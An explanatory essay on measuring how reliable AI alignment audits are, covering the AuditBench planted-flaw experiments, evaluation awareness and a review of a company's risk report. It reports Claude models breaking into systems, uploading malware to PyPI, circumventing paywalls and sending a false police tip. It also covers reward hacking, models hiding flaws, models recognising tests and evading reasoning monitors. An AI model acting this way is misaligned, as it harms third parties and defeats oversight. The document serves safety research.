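To measure how often evaluations are right, researchers need models whose flaws they already know. Waiting for released models to fail isn't enough, because a model that seems well behaved may have a flaw nobody has noticed. Some researchers therefore run planted-fault tests, in which they train a model to have a known flaw and see whether an auditor who doesn't know what it is can find it. The planted flaw provides a known right answer, as the invented cases did when Schuemie and colleagues tested drug-safety designs.

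### How often auditors find a planted flaw

For *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to seek high scores by exploiting weaknesses in the scoring, known as reward hacking, and to conceal this. Four teams who didn't know about this objective investigated the model, and three found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). That result is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 19% to 99%. All four teams also examined the same model, so the result is little evidence of how well they would find other flaws. None of them can repeat the test now that they know the answer.

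For AuditBench, Sheshadri and colleagues used an AI agent as the auditor because an agent can start afresh every time. They planted 14 flaws, including flattering users, inventing citations and favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. For each flaw, they made four versions of the same base model, giving 56 models in total. Two versions learned the flaw from documents that described it, and two from example conversations that showed it. In each pair, they trained one version more strongly against confessing.

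The agent questioned a model at length and then made ten guesses about its flaw. An audit succeeded if any guess was right. Sheshadri and colleagues ran 16 audits of every model with each of 13 sets of tools, four of which appear below.

| What the auditor could use | Audits that found the flaw |
| --- | --- |
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus a helper that gets the model to continue many varied pieces of raw text | 58.0% |
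| Chat, plus transcripts from Petri, an automated auditor with a stock set of scenarios | 30.9% |
| Chat, plus a tool that alters the model's internal activity to make it more honest | 22.3% |

The honesty tool had the worst record of the four, although a ranking by design would put it among the best because it acts on the model directly instead of relying on what the model reveals. It often made models confess to flaws they didn't have, and the auditor wasted time on false leads. Other tools that examine a model's internals helped a little with the easier models but made audits slightly less successful on models with the stronger training against confessing.

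The tools also tended to miss different flaws. With chat alone, the auditor found the flaw of caring too much about animal welfare in 60 of 64 audits, but that of agreeing with mistaken users in only 17. With Petri's transcripts, it found the first in 37 and the second in 41. A company that used both tools would miss fewer flaws than either one's overall success rate suggests.

Every model in AuditBench has a planted flaw, so the benchmark can measure misses but not false alarms. To learn how often an auditor reports a flaw in a sound model, researchers would have to include models with nothing planted as negative controls. Even these controls would be imperfect, because the base model may have flaws of its own.

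### Do planted flaws resemble natural ones?

Sheshadri and colleagues suspect that planted flaws are easier to find than natural ones. Researchers add them through brief, narrow training, which changes a small and recognizable part of the model, whereas a natural flaw may develop more diffusely. The auditor in these tests also knows there is something to find, but a company auditing a new model doesn't and has to decide when to stop looking.

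The planted flaws may be harder to detect than natural ones in one respect, because the AuditBench models were trained to resist confessing, while a model with a natural flaw might not hide it.

The auditor's success rate varied greatly with how researchers planted the same 14 flaws. Averaged across tools, it was 51.3% for models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confessing, and 22.2% for models that had learned from conversations and had the stronger training. In the second group, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than about two percentage points. Since changing the planting method can more than halve the success rate, the rate for natural flaws could easily fall outside this range.

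A more realistic approach is to train a model under conditions that cause a flaw and let the flaw develop. In September 2026, Anthropic described a version of Claude Opus 4.8 that it had trained on tasks that encouraged reward hacking. Anthropic put this version and eight ordinary Claude models into a simulation where they could complete their task only by attacking Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The altered version did so in 38% of runs, and the other eight never did. An auditor that could identify the altered version beforehand would have passed a more natural test than any in AuditBench, though only one such test.

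### What pre-release tests missed

Tests can also build a track record on natural flaws, if somebody compares what the tests found before release with what the model did later. Ideally, a company would publish how often the same behaviour occurred in testing and after release. Anthropic's September assessment gives part of this comparison for four incidents in which Claude models got into real computer systems without permission.

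All four incidents happened during cybersecurity exercises, not customer use. An outside partner had built the exercises and mistakenly left them connected to the internet, although the models were told they had no connection. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to PyPI, the public repository from which programmers install most Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used login details leaked from one of them to enter a security company's database.

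Anthropic admits that its pre-release auditing did not reveal misalignment this severe. The company had seen milder forms of the same behaviour, but it had never tried an exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signs about whether it was real. After the incidents, it built one on a simulated internet and counted how often each model took a severely harmful action, such as breaking into someone else's system.

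| Model | Runs with a severely harmful action | Involved in a real incident |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | Yes |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | No |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | No |
| Opus 5 | 31% | No |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | No |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | Yes |
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | Yes (an early version) |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | No |

The remaining incident involved an unreleased research model. Mythos 5 clearly stands out on the new test, but Anthropic designed the test after seeing what Mythos 5 had done, so this is not a successful prediction. The other two models in the table that had been involved in incidents got some of the lowest scores. This doesn't prove the test wrong, because the models may have had very different numbers of chances to misbehave on the real internet. Anthropic also warns that its automated tester tried to provoke harmful actions, so the percentages probably overestimate how often the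 models would take such actions in a fixed setting.

Anthropic's choice between two versions of Mythos 5 is stronger evidence about the ordinary tests. The company trained the first on tasks designed to teach appropriate limits, such as impossible tasks where only giving up was rewarded. It trained the second without these tasks, and staff found that version much more usable. In the alignment tests of the time, the second version did slightly worse than the first, but about as well as the earlier Mythos Preview and within the normal variation between training runs. Anthropic released the second version.

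Anthropic later built a test of biased reasoning, meaning a tendency to explain away rules or evidence that stand in the way of a task. On a scale from 1 to 10, where 10 is worst, Mythos Preview averaged about 2.4, Mythos 5 about 4 and the later Mythos 5.1 about 1.6. Anthropic now considers leaving out the extra training a mistake. The original tests had correctly shown which version was worse, but they made the difference look too small to matter.

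### What observation added

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) covers less serious behaviour that the company noticed while testing and using its models. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around restrictions to reach data that required a fee or an access token, and used link-shortening services to get past limits on a tool for fetching web pages.

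Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* describes two incidents. In the first, an Anthropic researcher was using Mythos 5 for ordinary work when the model found that a state agency's public dashboard gave every visitor a token, and used one to query the database without paying. In the second, during an evaluation that used example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Its instructions prohibited logging in and sharing personal information, but not submitting forms.

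Observation can reveal failures that few testers would have thought to check for, such as a model inventing murder tips. Companies can then add these failures to their tests. But like a list of failed trials, these cases don't show how often models fail.

Observers can miss failures too. The police department's filters marked the tip as spam on July 18, but Anthropic didn't discover it until September 28. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts for break-ins and found three of the four incidents. The fourth was in a set of transcripts the company had overlooked. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as severe.

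### Why a good record may not carry over

A test can't predict how a model will behave in use if the model recognizes the test and behaves differently during it. OpenAI reported in its November 2026 system card (the safety document that accompanies a new model) that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing when it was being evaluated. In some tests, it was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), for an earlier model, had already warned that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

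Suppose a model lies in 10% of the situations it believes are real and 1% of those it believes are tests. If it recognizes 80% of tests, testers will find lies in 2.8% of them. If its successor lies at the same rates but recognizes 95% of tests, they will find lies in about 1.5%. The successor will seem to lie about half as often, even though it lies just as often in real use.

Recognizing a test can also make a model look worse than it is. In every harmful run of Anthropic's recreated exercise, the model described some part of the situation as fake. It was right, and it might have behaved better if it had not recognized the simulation. It might also have behaved no better, since Mythos 5 repeatedly claimed to be in a simulation when it was on the real internet. Testers therefore don't know whether to adjust such scores up or down.

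Small changes to a test can also affect its results. Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* reports that, according to the company, results can depend on whether questions are multiple-choice and on the order of the answers. The company also warns that a model may handle the first message of a conversation well but respond inappropriately by the fifth. A model's record on single questions may therefore not show how it behaves in long conversations.

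AI models now do much of the testing. Claude Haiku 4.5 was the auditor in AuditBench, and Anthropic used Claude to review the 9.2 million transcripts flagged by the first stage of its larger search. But more capable models may not always be better judges. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) examined a difficult kind of judgement, choosing the better of two proposals for AI safety research. Experienced researchers scored the proposals, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs in which the researchers were confident and the scores differed by at least two points out of five.

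The highest-scoring model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of the pairs. Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers would agree on 77%. Two other models, Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol, scored near chance, although they were among the best at general tasks for AI agents. With 92 pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about ten percentage points either way, so the results can't show which model judges best. But they give no reason to assume that a model good at other work will judge research well.

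TASTE's reference standard is also imperfect, because the answers it counts as right are experts' opinions. If two researchers each independently chose the better proposal 87% of the time, they would agree 77% of the time, and a perfect judge might score only about 87%.

### METR's review of a company's safety claim

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) relies partly on track record. It claims that a model is very unlikely to have severe misalignment that affects its behaviour generally without the company knowing. It gives four arguments for this. Experience with earlier Claude models and the company's assessment of the current ones each suggest that such misalignment is unlikely. Experience with deliberately bad training and a review of the models' actual training each suggest that it is "somewhat unlikely".

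None of the four arguments is enough alone to justify "very unlikely", so the conclusion depends on their being at least partly independent, which they may not be. If the tests have a blind spot, Anthropic could have wrongly cleared both the earlier models and the current ones. The report's listed limitations include the possibility that models recognize evaluations more often than the company believes.

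Three METR researchers assessed the argument in October (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). They agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophic harm was low as of July 2026, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training were good. They thought the report was far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment, and they weren't confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. Examples left out of the public version of the report led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

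This review's design makes it fairly weak evidence. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, although it removed nothing and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions. Their reasoning is still useful because it separates what a model can do from what it tends to do. A model that can't carry out a catastrophic plan is safe in that respect whether or not it recognizes tests, provided it isn't hiding its abilities. But this reassurance stops applying as models improve, and a long record of harmless behavior by models that couldn't have done such harm is poor evidence of how a more capable model will behave.

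### Ranking four pieces of evidence

Suppose a company claims, "This model does not deceive its users." To make the claim testable, a panel counts a model as deceptive if it knowingly tells users something false in at least one conversation in 100. The company offers four pieces of evidence, none of which revealed any deception:

- In a randomized experiment, testers gave the model 2,000 simulated tasks and chose by lot which of them would be impossible. Graders who didn't know which were which found no more false reports of success on the impossible tasks than on the others.
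- An automated auditor questioned the model for a week.
- A monitoring program checked 100,000 real conversations.
- The model said, when asked, that it does not deceive users.

The experiment ranks first on strength of design because it has a comparison group, random assignment and blinded graders. The audit ranks second because the auditor can pursue suspicions but has nothing to compare the answers with. Monitoring ranks third because nobody controls what users ask and the program often can't determine whether an answer is true. The model's own denial ranks last.

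To measure each method's track record, the company trains 40 models to deceive and 40 similar ones not to. It has staff use all 80 for ordinary work and applies the four methods without revealing which models are which. The results below are invented. The fifth column shows the probabilities they would give if 20% of new models were deceptive.

| Evidence | Rank by design | Deceptive models caught | Honest models wrongly flagged | Probability of deception after a clean result | Rank by record |
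| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Randomized experiment | 1 | 12 of 40 | 2 of 40 | 16% | 3 |
| Audit | 2 | 20 of 40 | 4 of 40 | 12% | 2 |
| Monitoring | 3 | 28 of 40 | 4 of 40 | 8% | 1 |
| The model's denial | 4 | 2 of 40 | 0 of 40 | 19% | 4 |

To update the odds of deception after a clean result, the panel multiplies them by the share of deceptive models that the method misses, then divides by the share of honest models that it clears. Monitoring misses 30% of deceptive models and clears 90% of honest ones, so a clean result cuts the odds to a third, from 1:4 to 1:12, which is a probability of about 8%.

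The experiment falls from first to third because many of the deceptive models recognized the simulated tasks and reported honestly on them. Random assignment can't correct this, since both groups of tasks were simulated. Monitoring rises from third to first because it covered ordinary work that gave the models no sign of a test. The audit stays second because the models recognized some of its questions too, but the auditor could vary the questions until they failed to recognize a few.

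The denial still ranks last because nearly all the deceptive models also denied being deceptive. In July, Anthropic accepted Claude's stated belief that the attacks were part of a simulation, but in September it said it should not have made such strong claims based only on what the model said. Mythos 5 was also more willing to admit possible harm when told that no outside observer would see its answer. An admission of deception, however, would be stronger evidence than an alarm from any other method, because none of the 40 honest models confessed. The false confessions in AuditBench are still a reason to check any admission.

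The panel shouldn't treat the new order as settled. Monitoring's lead of 28 to 20 over the audit could be luck. The deception was also planted, so under the combined rule the panel would discount the record. If the false alarms stay the same and the audit still catches half of the deceptive models, monitoring keeps its lead only if it catches more than half, which it might not. When Anthropic ran one of its monitors on the Mythos 5 break-in, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the model's reasoning had described everything as a simulation. With that reasoning removed, the monitor flagged about 50%.

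If the methods made their mistakes independently, combining the four clean results would lower the probability of deception to about 3%. If the other three methods missed every deceptive model that monitoring missed, the probability would stay at 8%. A shared weakness, such as models recognizing that they are being tested, would put the probability between those two figures.

### Failures too rare to leave a record

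The example concerns a model that lies in at least one conversation in 100. By the formula for short records, 100,000 clean conversations could not rule out a rate of 3 in 100,000, even with perfect monitoring. That rate may be acceptable for small lies about whether a program passed its tests, but not if a single lie could hide an attempt to disable a company's safeguards. No company could collect enough clean conversations to rule out one such lie.

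More tests of the same kind wouldn't help much. The three incidents that Anthropic found in its first search involved six of about 141,000 runs. A random sample of 150 runs would have had less than a 1% chance of including one of the six. Yet when Anthropic recreated the circumstances, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs. The failure was rare mainly because the circumstances were rare. Testers could have found it with a few dozen runs if they had thought of the right situation, but they can't learn from a track record which situation to try next.

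When a catastrophe has never happened, testers have no incident to recreate. A panel then has to rely mostly on design, meaning reasons to think that the model lacks the necessary abilities or couldn't get past the safeguards. Parts of that argument can still have a track record. A company can plant attacks and count how many its monitors catch, or hire people to try to break out of its sealed test systems and count how often they succeed. These checks are worth doing, since all four of Anthropic's incidents began in an exercise that was supposed to have no internet connection.
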